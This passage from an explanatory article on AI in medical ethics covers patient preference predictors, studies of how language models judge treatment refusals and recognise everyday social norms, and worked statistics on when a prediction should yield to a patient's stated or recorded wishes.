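Others worry about its effect on families who do have a say. A daughter may find it hard to argue with a program that appears to speak for her father. Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore the prediction, unless the patient asked for the program to be used, and want people to remain responsible for the decision. They think a disagreement could also be useful if it led the daughter to notice she was thinking of her own needs. But if hospitals make staff explain every decision that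 departs from the prediction, and none that agree with it, people will tend to agree.

### How language models judge refusals

A doctor or a robot could also ask a general language model what to do when a patient refuses treatment. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* with 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, seven of which focused on refusals. In one, an ambulance crew reaches David, a 79-year-old with chest pain who has been in hospital for similar pain before. He is distressed but knows who and where he is, and he refuses any intervention. The models had to say whether the crew should take him to hospital, answering yes or no.

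A panel of five physicians answered the same cases. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the majority of the panel in 27 cases, Llama 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22. Tossing a coin would have produced about 22. The researchers then revised the prompts, and agreement rose to 39, 40 and 38 cases, in the same order.

This improvement is weak evidence of how the models would handle new cases, because the researchers revised the prompts until they could reduce the disagreements no further, then measured agreement on the same 44 cases. Some revisions also hinted at the answer. In one case, Rachel, a nine-year-old with a broken elbow, arrives at the emergency department with her teacher. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could operate, but no when the question was changed to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The new wording named the norm that the model had overlooked,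 which nobody would do on a real ward.

Those three models are now old. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 60 short dilemmas, asking each model three times whether to go ahead with a proposed action. In pairwise comparisons, the models' answers agreed 79 percent of the time. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on which model the hospital bought.

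The researchers set no correct answers, so neither agreement nor consistency shows that the models were right. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, gave the same answer all three times in every case, yet it approved only 17 percent of the proposed actions, compared with about 40 percent for the others. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer at least once in nine of the 60 cases, although it reported a typical confidence of 85 percent. A robot that queries such a model for advice should do so more than once and bring in a person if the answers differ.

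Language models may give too little weight to beneficence, the duty to do what is good for the patient. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did worst on beneficence and best on autonomy and justice, and that they often put autonomy or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models put the equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. However, an AI model wrote the cases in that study, and the models' answers were not compared with those of clinicians. Favouring autonomy would protect a patient who is capable of deciding and refuses an operation, but it could harm one who refuses because of delirium, unless the model first checks whether the patient has the capacity to decide.

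Approving of autonomy in general is also different from acting on what a particular patient says. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) can separate the two because it gives each of four models the same medical case with and without a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than its length. The model recommends a treatment, rates how aggressive it is from 1 to 5, and reports whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. If a model reports an influence but its recommendation and rating are the same either way, it has mentioned the patient's wish without acting on it. This would be a good way to check whether a system can do the value-flexible ranking that McDougall wanted from Watson.

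### Recognising a norm in a scene

A robot on a ward or in the street will not usually receive a written description of the problem. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested whether models that accept text and images could recognise five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person.

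Researchers used GPT-4o to write six versions of a story about each of five norms. In two versions, a character follows the norm, either with or without praise. In three others, a character breaks it and faces no consequences, receives gentle advice or is scolded. In the sixth, somebody also punishes the bystanders who failed to object. GPT-4o then turned the 30 stories into four-panel comic strips. Five models answered eight questions about each story and each strip, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

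| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

GPT-4o made 3 mistakes in 240 answers about the text and 18 in 240 about the images. The models were worst at recognising punishment of the bystanders, with a median accuracy of 75 percent on those stories. GPT-4o might have had an advantage with strips it had drawn itself, so Chowdhury and colleagues had a different program draw the littering stories, and GPT-4o still did best.

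Six of the eight questions needed only a yes or no, and the right answer was usually no, because most stories contained no praise, scolding or punished bystanders. Judging by the researchers' description of the stories, a program that always answered no would have been right on about 69 percent of these questions, which makes the lower image scores look weaker. Newer models would probably do better than these five, though.

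Two of the researchers decided the correct answers. Two outsiders checked one norm each and agreed with them almost completely, as one would expect with norms this familiar. The stories were also easier than real scenes because each contained only one norm, and the four panels left out everything irrelevant to it. A robot facing the bathroom dilemma has to recognise two norms at once. The test included no case where the character was right to break the norm.

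Chowdhury and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which models such as GPT-4 followed norms in driving tasks that included crossing intersections and travelling in a convoy. Recognising that a man in the road is a police officer, and that his wave means "stay" and not "go", is harder, because the norm depends on details of a moving scene that would already be interpreted in a text description.

A robot could use a language model to suggest which norms apply, then use explicit rules to decide what to do. But if the model failed to detect that a patient was shaking her head, the robot would apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. Before taking an action that is hard to undo, the robot should therefore check the model's reading of the situation, for example by asking the patient whether she is refusing.

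### When a prediction contradicts a stated wish

Suppose a patient is recorded as refusing a treatment, but a predictor's output is that she would accept it. Records can be wrong because of slips, misunderstandings or later changes of mind, so assume that this one has a 95 percent chance of being right. Assume also that the predictor is right 70 percent of the time and that nothing else favours either answer. The probability that she refuses is then about 89 percent. Acceptance would be more likely than refusal only if the predictor were more accurate than the record, and no published predictor comes close to 95 percent accuracy.

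Even a more accurate predictor would have no authority over a patient who has the capacity to decide for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement begins only when she loses that capacity. Her refusal is a decision as well as evidence about what she wants. She may decide something that nobody who knew her would have expected, and a system that held her to its prediction would keep her from changing.

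A patient's valid advance refusal should also outrank a prediction, because she made it to govern the time when she could no longer speak. A prediction that contradicts the record can still be a reason to check. A nurse could ask a conscious patient whether she has changed her mind, or look for a newer document if the patient is unconscious. When a directive is vague, a prediction and what the patient told her family may help them interpret it.

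Predictions are also least reliable for people whose wishes are unusual, and high average accuracy can hide this. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 similar patients want resuscitation and 200 do not. A predictor based only on what most of them want would predict yes for everyone, so it would be right about 80 percent of the patients but wrong about all 200 who do not want resuscitation. The patients' relatives know them better but make more mistakes overall, and are right about 70 percent of those who want resuscitation and 70 percent of those who do not.

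| | Right about the 800 who want it | Right about the 200 who do not | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Relatives | 560 | 140 | 70% |

The predictor does better on the comparison that researchers usually report, but a hospital that switched to it would resuscitate all 200 patients who did not want to be resuscitated. Tests should therefore give separate results for people who want a treatment and people who don't. A predictor should also show how divided similar patients were, so that a family does not take the majority's preference as proof of what their mother wants.

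In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A program trained on these orders might predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation even if he had firmly decided against it. It would also treat the effects of mistrust as patients' preferences. Leaving race out of the data might not solve this, since a patient's address or choice of hospital can reveal much of the same information.

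Using a predictor to draft an advance directive while the patient can still read and correct it avoids most of these difficulties. Earp and colleagues report that Ballantyne and Style suggested this use. A patient who wants what most people want might approve the draft in a few minutes, and others could cross out the wrong answers. The hospital would then have a stated wish to follow instead of a prediction.
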